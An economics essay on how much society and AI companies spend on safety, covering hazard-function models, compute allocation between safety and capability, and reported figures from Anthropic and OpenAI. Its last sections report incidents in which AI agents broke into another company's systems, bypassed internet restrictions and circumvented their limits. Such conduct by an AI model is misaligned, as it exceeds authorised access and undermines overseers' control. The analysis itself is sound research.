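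**The value of life.** Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on the paper, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the threat. But in *Existential AI risk* (2025), she points out that Jones treats extinction as equal to the sum of everyone's individual deaths, although society may not behave as if it were.

Chevalier tested this with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimated that American planetary defence had lowered the average American's risk of dying in an asteroid strike by 12 in a million over ten years, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Across 340 million people, that averts about 4,100 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable figure in Jones's work is $7.5 million, because ten years of life have passed. Her estimate is rough and assumes that every dollar of asteroid defence was equally productive. Spending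 might also be low because voters and governments neglect remote dangers, which is the mistake Jones wants to correct.

Jones is confident that spending should rise, though not about how much. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's magazine. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a different model in which even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety. A small corrected optimum can still be large in dollars, since 0.18 percent of American GDP is about $52 billion a year. But AI safety is underfunded only if the next dollar would have some positive effect, and none of these calculations measures that effect.

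### Where the money would go

A country that spent $290 billion on AI safety next year could pay for 290,000 researchers if each cost $1 million a year, including computers. Jones's function has no delays or shortages, so a dollar spent in the first year does as much good as a dollar spent in the tenth. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about his paper, asked how much risk reduction a dollar would buy and feared that even $100 billion a year could do more harm than good.

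One reply is that safety expenditure includes the output people give up by working more slowly, as in Oi's factory, as well as research. A country could delay the use of a dangerous system, lose some income and count the loss as part of x, without hiring anyone. Lashkari doubts that Jones can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, because most proposed safety measures affect both. Jones's model also fixes income in advance, so it would understate the cost of a delay that made the country poorer later.

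A low ξ describes wasted money well enough, but it cannot describe spending that increases the danger, because the function never rises with x. Suppose that spending a year's GDP on safety research lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, as in the baseline, but that the research also makes AI more capable and multiplies the remaining risk by four thirds. The risk is then back at 1 percent. If the effect on capability is larger, the marginal product of safety spending is negative, like that of the third aircraft engine. The same problem arises inside a company, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that it can change which allocations a regulator can afford.

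### The comparison with Covid

Jones opens with the pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

He admits the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to spend. Lashkari notes that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of fighting it were fairly clear, while the danger from AI is more speculative and the investment needed is less well defined. People also knew how staying at home would protect them. The comparison therefore supports placing a high value on survival but provides no evidence about ξ.

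The benefits of Covid precautions also went largely to those who took them. People who stayed at home reduced their own risk the most, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. If AI could kill everyone, American spending would protect people in every country, so each country would have a reason to let others pay, just as defenders free-ride in a total-effort system. Jones avoids this problem by having everyone spend the same amount together. Chevalier adds that if rich countries restrained their AI industries, others might respond by expanding theirs, which would go beyond free-riding because it could increase the danger.

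### Altruistic donors

A selfish person ignores the benefits to everyone else. When Jones adds one future generation, the same size as the present population and with lives worth twice as much, the best level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. People who would make sacrifices to save foreigners also have a reason to spend more, since a lower risk of extinction protects foreigners too.

The cost per life saved depends on whose lives are counted. In the baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That saves an expected 850,000 American lives at about $34 million each, well above the $10 million standard. Worldwide, it saves an expected 20 million of 8 billion people, at roughly $1.4 million each. A government that valued foreigners' lives as highly as its citizens' would find the programme worthwhile even after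 counting the costs of all ten years.

A donor might still prefer another cause. The best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, according to a commenter on the forum post. For a donor, the proper comparison is with $1.4 million. On these assumptions, health charities are nearly 300 times as cost-effective, unless the donor gives great weight to future generations or finds AI safety projects far more productive than the average dollar in Jones's model. The commenter instead compared the $5,000 with Jones's $10 million, which is what Americans will pay for their own safety rather than the cost of saving someone else.

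### When growth itself changes the risk

Jones expects AI to make people much richer, but in his function their wealth and technology have no direct effect on the danger. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner include such an effect. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the hazard rate

δ = δ̄A^αx^β

where A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume. The letter x now means almost the opposite of Jones's x. It is the share of potential output that people do consume, and the remaining share, 1 − x, is what they sacrifice for safety. The constant δ̄ sets the general level of danger. Since consumption is C = Ax, the same formula can be written

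δ = δ̄A^(α − β)C^β

Danger rises with consumption if technology stays the same. When β is greater than α, better technology reduces danger at a given level of consumption, because the extra capacity goes into safety.

In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. When technology doubles, the hazard rate doubles if people consume all the gains, and halves if they keep consumption at the old level and devote the gains to safety. The economy can therefore follow what they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which danger rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough to value safety more than extra consumption. Whether it falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

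In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, people also spend nothing on safety at first, for about 25 years from the present, while the hazard rate climbs from 0.1 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature potentially unappealing and trace it to the finite benefit of the first unit of safety spending, a property Jones's function shares. If the curve were infinitely steep at zero spending, some spending would be worthwhile from the start, and the long-run path would stay the same.

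Growth reduces total risk in this model partly because it shortens the time people spend in dangerous conditions. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the probability of long-run survival from about 65 percent to nearly 66 percent. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stopping technological progress is safe only if no existing technology is risky. The growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

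This argument applies best to dangers that persist for as long as a technology exists, such as those from nuclear weapons. Developing a technology may also be dangerous in itself, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference-slide example of an AI system with unknown but immediate effects. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it earlier doesn't change the total. Faster growth does increase the risk from development if experiments are more dangerous when many run at once. The safest growth rate may then be limited, but it remains positive as long as existing technology poses any danger, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

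The newsletter concludes that caution should mean directing technological progress rather than slowing it. That goes beyond the model, which compares faster and slower progress in all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that speeding up vaccines while slowing research that helps people engineer pathogens could be safer than speeding up or slowing both. Evaluating a pause in AI development alone would need a separate analysis.

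The shape of the hazard function is again an assumption. Growiec and Prettner consider two milder alternatives. In one, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, and in the other it has a fixed ceiling. With the logarithm, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard rate instead of multiplying it, so steady growth raises the danger much more slowly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism also depends on governments buying more safety as their people get richer. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology accelerates, and survival becomes impossible. Carl Shulman, whose criticism of the earlier work comes up in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected to treating risk policy as one decision by the whole world. Rival governments may each spend too little even when all are rich enough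 to want more safety.

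## Compute in an AI company: safety and capability from one input

Jones's model treats safety spending as a sum of money and does not specify what the money buys. In an AI company, much of it would buy compute, meaning the use of chips, data centres and electricity. The same chips can make a model safer or more capable. A manager who decides how to divide them is in much the same position as Oi's factory owner, whose inputs produced both goods and injuries. Unlike the factory owner, though, the manager may find that progress in capability makes the safety work harder.

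Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe this with two production functions:

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

p = B × X_p^β

X_s is the compute the company uses for safety, and X_p is the compute it uses for performance. The odds that the company does not cause a disaster are s, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β are their elasticities. If α is 0.5, four times as much safety compute doubles the odds.

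The parameter θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance, p, improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the company does more safety work. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. θ could be negative where customers want both performance and safety, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe.

Putting the second equation into the first gives

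s = (A/B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If the company multiplies both uses of compute by c, the odds change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

Growth therefore makes the company less safe whenever θβ is greater than α, even though the safety budget grows as fast as the rest. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. The exponent is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so quadrupling both uses of compute multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by 4^(−0.25), or about 0.71. A company that started at 9 to 1 ends at about 6.4 to 1, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from 10 to 13.6 percent. To stay at 9 to 1, it would have needed eight times as much safety compute as it started with.

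Safety compute and risk rise together here, as safety officers and injuries do in the quarry example. But without the extra safety compute, the odds would have dropped to about 3.2 to 1.

### The price of compute

Jensen and colleagues use these functions to study companies that race to develop a new technology. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone loses. Each company chooses its two amounts of compute to get the best outcome it can, given the others' choices.

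When the companies are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. This is the same condition as before, because a higher price leads companies to buy less compute for both safety and capability, which helps only if buying more for both would make a safe outcome less likely. With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is 1, so a tax on compute would help if θ were 1.5 and do harm if it were 0.5.

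The effect of subsidizing a single company depends partly on the size of the subsidy. A very large one makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals cannot keep up and the leader can afford to use its cheap compute for safety. This holds only if winning is worth a fixed amount, since a company that profits from every improvement would have other uses for the compute. A modest subsidy can make things worse, even when it goes to the somewhat more careful company, because the rival may cut corners to catch up. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that changing prices does not look especially promising, and that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

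The evidence for the functions is thin. Many experiments show that neural network performance follows a power law in compute. For safety, Jensen and colleagues cite two papers that found power laws on some safety benchmarks, which are proxy measures, and they acknowledge that far less research exists. They also mention a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, but it concerns the number of parameters, which is related to compute but not the same. They vary θ instead of estimating it, so the sign of the effect remains unknown. They checked that each of their claims about equilibrium held by solving their model by computer for many combinations of parameter values, but they did not prove the claims.

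### Safety as a stock of knowledge

In that model, each company chooses its compute once, so the model doesn't include time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, instead treats safety research as building knowledge that continues to protect people later. His scenario begins when AI systems can automate the engineering of new AI systems and ends when they outperform the best human experts in every field. At full speed, this "takeoff period" lasts 18 months. The company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.

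If S is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard rate of a catastrophe is

hazard rate = (hazard rate with no safety knowledge) × e^(−S)

Each month S grows by

0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share/5%)]

The first part of the bracket represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company learns by studying the models it already has in use. The second part has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

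| Share of compute for safety | Speed of learning | Knowledge after a year | Hazard rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 1.91 | 1.98 | 0.14 |

The exponential resembles Jones's risk function, but in Jones's model a dollar has the same effect whenever people spend it. Here, a month of learning protects only the months that follow. Time is also an input, because knowledge grows even if the company doesn't increase its safety budget.

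The formula depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a 5 percent share is four times as much compute after a year, yet it adds no more knowledge per month. This might be reasonable if larger models take proportionally more compute to study. Otherwise the formula understates what a growing safety budget can do.

Slowing capability research increases one danger and reduces another. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Gan separates the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. A slower company is exposed to the danger of having the technology for more months. It faces the danger of developing it the same number of times, but with more safety knowledge each time. With Gan's numbers, the reduction outweighs the increase. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the increase would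 outweigh the reduction, and slowing capability research would add danger, apart from the effect of the compute it freed for safety.

### Who gives up the compute

A company that wants more compute for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to reduce the risk as far as possible without letting customers lose more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

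At a constant rate, this limit allows the company to raise its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent entirely by reducing services to customers. The table shows what happens if the company then moves one more percentage point of its compute to safety. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, and services are measured on an index that Gan constructed.

| Source of the extra percentage point | Fall in cumulative hazard | Services lost | Fall in hazard per unit of services lost |
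|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the compute it frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to grow. But it also delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months. In the scenario, capability research is no longer needed after that point, and customers may get its share of the compute. If they can use all of it, they lose a lot by waiting, so it is better to take the extra safety compute from them now. If they cannot use it, it is better to take the compute from capability research. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5 percent of all compute.

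This advice depends on the starting point. If customers can accept losing more than about 30 percent of their services, capability research becomes the source with the smaller loss at the margin, even when customers can use all the freed compute. The same happens at the original limit on lost services if capability research initially takes more than 64 percent of compute, as Gan thinks one company's 2026 accounts suggest. The advice also depends on how quickly extra services lose value for customers, a rate Gan chose rather than measured.

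### Why early spending is worth more

With a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Varying the share over time lowers the probability considerably more, for the same loss to customers. In the best schedule he found that leaves capability research unchanged, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and gradually returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale, which lowers the probability to 51 percent. A much simpler schedule, which starts with 25.8 percent in safety and switches back to 5 percent in a single step, lowers it to 52.1 percent.

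Early safety work is more valuable partly because it protects people from nearly all the danger to come. Three quarters of the hazard lies in the second half of the capability scale, which the company covers in only about the last three of the 18 months. Early work also takes fewer services away from customers, because the company has fewer chips at the beginning and its models are worse, so a given share of compute provides less.

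Better models might reverse this advice by making safety research more productive, either because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones or because AI could do some of the work. Gan calculates that the productivity of safety research would have to rise more than threefold over the period before it could make sense to increase safety compute relative to customers' compute. But he assumes that help from AI makes capability research ten times as fast for the same compute, and he assumes no such help for safety research. Anyone who expects AI to help both kinds of research equally has a reason to doubt that so much of the safety work should come first.

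### Where the percentages come from

The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from one scenario's assumed risks and is not an estimate. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, judged that development at full speed would carry a 75 percent risk and that strict safety rules would cut this to 40 percent. Gan treated those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk that much. This calculation gave the 0.086 in the learning formula.

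The figure for the productivity of safety research therefore comes from a judgement about how much risk a pause would leave, whereas a study of nurses or inspectors would try to measure productivity. If the pause would leave a risk of 30 percent, the best schedule of the same kind gives a risk of 43 percent instead of 51. If the pause would leave 50 percent, the best schedule gives 58 percent.

Gan also reports results for a starting risk of 25 percent, which falls to 14 percent. The schedule removes just under half of the cumulative hazard in both this case and the 75 percent case. The hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting risk is 75 percent, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25 percent. Readers who think the starting risk is much lower can apply the same proportion to their own figure if they accept the rest of the model.

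Much depends on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe. In a version where the danger continues, a constant safety share with the same limit on lost services leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan also tested what happens if safety research advances capability. Progress then slows less and customers lose fewer services, so the regulator could have demanded more safety work, but only if it had known about the effect in advance.

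### Safety that companies cannot buy

At Gan's starting allocation, half of all safety learning happens without dedicated compute. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) go further in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where safety advances at a fixed rate and companies cannot buy more of it. The safety level might represent the state of outside research or how well institutions have prepared.

Two companies each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while the safety level rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both companies' capabilities are at or below the safety level. When either company's capability exceeds it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any time. The marginal product of safety compute is zero in this model. A company can reduce the risk only by developing more slowly, which is the part of Oi's safety expenditure that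 does not appear in the accounts.

Profit-seeking companies may still limit their capability. Let a be the rate at which a company's profit rises with its own capability, and b the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability rises. In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever capability is above the safety level.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), the companies race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
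- If λ is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable outcomes.
- If λ is above (1 − g)a, keeping pace with safety is stable and permanent racing is not.

These results apply to companies whose choices depend only on the current levels of capability and safety. For example, if a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard rate of 0.7, the companies might race or might keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. As with the paper mills, identical resources can produce very different levels of safety. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer stable at that hazard rate. This is because a company gives up less speed by keeping to a safe pace when safety advances faster. A government that paid for outside safety research could therefore change how companies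 behave, even if the companies spent nothing on safety themselves.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies use new models internally before releasing them, one company can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle case above, a safe pace may then last only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

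### What competition does to the choice

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also applies his model of safety knowledge to competing companies. He compares three companies that race with three that follow a common rule set to serve their joint interests. The racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, while those following the common rule take 69 months with a 4.1 percent risk.

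Most of this difference comes from time. After 69 months at the ordinary 5 percent safety share, the learning formula multiplies the hazard rate by less than 0.003. Requiring every racing company to put 25 percent of its compute into safety lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent. A rule about budgets lowers the risk much less here than a rule about speed, largely because the learning formula gives time full effect and compute diminishing returns. The 18 months are also an assumption. Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half of their compute into capability research, as in the original scenario.

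A company that holds back on its own achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), as Gan summarises it, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts more of it from safety to speed.

Economists disagree about whether greater danger would restrain the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because each company can gain by staying at a safe level and its rival may do the same in response. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that it does not. If a catastrophe would ruin both companies whichever caused it, and the rival will press ahead anyway, a company cannot escape the danger by waiting. The loss from a catastrophe then counts equally against waiting and going ahead, so it does not affect the company's decision, however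 large it is. Whether danger restrains the race therefore depends largely on whether companies can see and respond to each other's restraint. Tan proposes making the company that deploys an unsafe system bear a private liability, and having the winner share the prize.

Competition can also increase safety spending, at least against ordinary errors such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers wrong legal advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides an AI model to several competing firms. The cost of accidents is

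b/n^β

where n is the amount of data used for safety training, b sets the scale of the cost and β measures how quickly training reduces it. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost. This has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's ratio formula for computer breaches.

The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win sales from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because the firms that use it keep part of the benefit. The supplier's safety training helps every firm, so the shortfall may be in the more widely useful kind of safety work. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes, whose victims may have no dealings with any of these companies.

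### How much safety each level of capability needs

Jensen and colleagues note that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses "safety tax" to mean the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. A safety tax function gives the safety investment needed at each level of capability to keep risk at a chosen level. It is the inverse of a safety production function because it gives the input needed for a chosen output.

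Jensen and colleagues' equations imply such a function. Holding the odds s constant and solving for safety compute gives

X_s = constant × X_p^(θβ/α)

Suppose that α and β are again 0.5 and that safety compute equal to 10 percent of capability compute is just enough for a company today. The table shows the percentage it would need later.

| Capability compute, compared with today | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
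|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 times as much | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 16 times as much | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 times as much | 1% | 10% | 100% |

A promise to spend a fixed percentage on safety would be more than enough in the first column and far too little in the last. The tax also depends on how much risk people accept. Doubling the odds of safety from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, which cuts the chance of disaster from 10 to about 5 percent, takes four times the safety compute, so a 10 percent tax becomes 40 percent.

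Under a power law, the tax can only rise forever, fall forever or stay the same, but in practice it may follow another path. Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Once surgeons had learned to sterilise their instruments, they could do so for each new operation at little extra cost. Other problems, such as computer security, need new work as the technology changes. A technology with both kinds of problem might need the most safety work in the middle of its development, when it is already dangerous and researchers are still looking for solutions. A budget that was ample on average could then be too small during that period.

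In Gan's model, part of the tax is an unavoidable delay. If new capabilities raise the underlying hazard rate tenfold, S must grow by ln 10, or about 2.3, to return the hazard rate to its previous level. By the learning formula, this takes about 27 months with 5 percent of compute in safety, 22 months with 10 percent and 18 months with 20 percent. Even at 70 percent, the highest share Gan allows, it takes about 11 months.

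## What AI companies put into safety and what can be measured of the result

Gan's model starts with an AI company using 5 percent of its compute for safety research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, reports a similar figure. In one week of July, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development (R&D). Other figures exist for money, staff and compute, but they can't be added together because they count different things.

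### Anthropic's 6 percent

The safety share of research compute depends on how Anthropic classified work that serves both safety and capability. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced both equally, and therefore called its figure conservative. Suppose that, of 100 units of research compute, 6 serve safety alone, 14 serve both purposes equally and 80 serve capability alone. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6 percent. Splitting the shared work evenly would make it 13 percent, and counting all of it as safety would make it 20 percent.

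Anthropic also published a figure of 12 percent, which the press has explained in different ways. Soni describes it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the same explanation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which dates the week to 13–20 July, instead describes it as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. That would mean the figure does not measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which would be only one kind of safety work.

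Measuring compute also leaves out much of the work people do. Anthropic cautioned, Business Today reports, that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher who spends a month reading records of a model's behaviour may find a serious flaw and add almost nothing to the 6 percent. The figure also covers a single week, so it depends on what was running at the time. A large training run for a new model would lower the safety share even if the safety researchers carried on as before.

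### OpenAI's 20 percent

In 2023 OpenAI promised much more. As Gan summarises the pledge, the company would devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. This is work to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people pursue the goals people intend. Because "to date" fixes the amount, the pledge becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company grows. It is also unclear whether the 20 percent is an annual amount or the total for all four years.

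Suppose a company has 100 units of compute a year when it makes such a pledge, and its total then doubles every year.

| Year | Total compute | Safety share if the pledge means 20 units a year | Safety share if it means 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The company could keep its promise in full and end up with less than one percent of its compute in alignment research.

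OpenAI does not seem to have met even the weaker version. Jeremy Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team that was to receive the compute, who said that OpenAI never delivered it. According to Quartz's summary of his findings, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. A later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Under the weaker version, the team should have had about 5 percent at first, so 2 percent would be enough only if OpenAI's total compute had already grown two and a half times.

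OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned, and Fortune (2024) relayed a report that the company would fold it into broader research. If researchers measured safety spending by the team's budget, they would see it fall to zero. To measure it by the work people did, they would need records that OpenAI has not published, and they might find that little had changed or that the work had stopped.

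### Dollars, staff and donations

Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute, according to the Los Angeles Times' article on its share prospectus, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Gan cites an estimate that about 60 percent of the compute spending was for R&D, which is roughly $4.4 billion. If safety work had used 6 percent of that R&D compute, its share would have been about $264 million, or 2 percent of operating expenses.

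This estimate applies a share from one week of 2026 to the whole of 2025, and it leaves out salaries. It does help compare the two companies, because OpenAI's 20 percent referred to all its compute and Anthropic's 6 percent only to research compute. Anthropic's share of all its compute would be about 3.6 percent. The comparison is still inexact, because OpenAI's pledge covered only alignment, while "safety work" can include protection against misuse.

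The same share of computing power can also be a different amount at each company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had over 1 million. One percent would then be the equivalent of about 17,000 chips at OpenAI and probably over 10,000 at Anthropic.

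Staff figures are scarcer. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and "other", with no category for safety, and it cannot separate out Anthropic's staff costs. One of the few precise figures is for outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026, and that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. That is two person-years of work, which would be easy to enter in a production function but gives little indication of the size of OpenAI's own safety staff.

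Some researchers count publications instead. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model classify the companies' research posts. A reader objected that the count would understate Anthropic's interest in safety, because many of its safety posts appear only on a separate website. Publications are also a poor measure of effort, since an engineer who repairs a filter may never write about it, and a team can publish a lot about a minor problem.

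Figures for donations are weak too. EA Crux Project, an online wiki that appears to be machine-written, credits Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with more than $150 million of lifetime giving to AI safety, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna with about $336 million. It lists the second sum as 12 percent of the couple's total giving of more than $4 billion, but 12 percent of $4 billion would be $480 million. If the amounts are roughly right, these donors have given less than $500 million in total to AI safety, which is under twice the estimate for one year of safety compute at Anthropic.

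Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round. He may have hoped to make AI safer by doing so, but the company also used its investors' money to build more capable models, so whether the investment counts as safety spending depends on the definition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a similar case from the company's prospectus, a $200 million commitment for work with governments on how AI changes economies and society. Counting that as safety would nearly double the total if the company spent it all in one year. Public money is also hard to classify, since a government institute that tests models for hacking ability serves national security as well as AI safety.

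Definitions matter most when someone proposes a spending target. Gan mentions that Bengio and colleagues want at least a third of AI R&D spending to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent isn't directly comparable with that target because it excludes salaries, dual-purpose work and most of what people would call ethical use.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose and chip-hours of every computing job, and suggest where to draw the line between capability research and other research. They argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to verify a large shift of compute away from capability research. But if the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, it is larger than Anthropic's entire estimated safety share.

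### What a pause costs

Oi counts the output a firm gives up for safety as safety expenditure. By that definition, some of the largest safety spending of 2026 is not in any safety budget. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI then paused some of its training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

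In September, after an agent got past a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

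The cost of the idle chips is the easiest part to estimate. If a company that spends $4.4 billion a year on research compute stopped all its research for two weeks, it would waste about $170 million. That is nearly two thirds of the $264 million that Anthropic's safety research might use in a year. OpenAI's August pause probably wasted a smaller share of its compute, since it covered only one kind of training. A company can also move chips to other work. In a passage of its prospectus that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If customers are waiting for capacity, a pause in training may even bring in some extra revenue.

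The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A company with revenue of $5 billion a month might expect a new model to raise this by 4 percent, with half of the extra revenue spent on the chips needed to serve it. Each month of delay would then cost $100 million in profit. Nobody can do this calculation properly for GPT-6.1 Astra, because it requires the revenue from a model that never went on sale.

OpenAI might not have earned some of that revenue even if it had released the model sooner. Companies that buy AI agents want them to stay within their instructions, so a model that doesn't is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone, in which case the delay was partly ordinary quality control. The same difficulty arose with the paper mills, since a measure that prevents accidents can also raise output.

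Stopping also costs a company and society different amounts. A company that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals, but for society much of this loss is a transfer, because the customers still get a similar service from someone else. This helps to explain Anthropic's position in its prospectus, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* summarises as a refusal to slow down on its own. Under an agreement among all the large companies, each would lose fewer customers, though the public could lose more because better models would be delayed everywhere.

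Companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, so taking a model offline for safety reasons can add another hidden cost. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI once took an internal model offline after it had circumvented its restrictions, and an employee said that this came "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI's researchers presumably worked more slowly without the model. Estimating the cost would require knowing how much faster they had worked with it and what the lost progress was worth.

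### What extra safety work achieves

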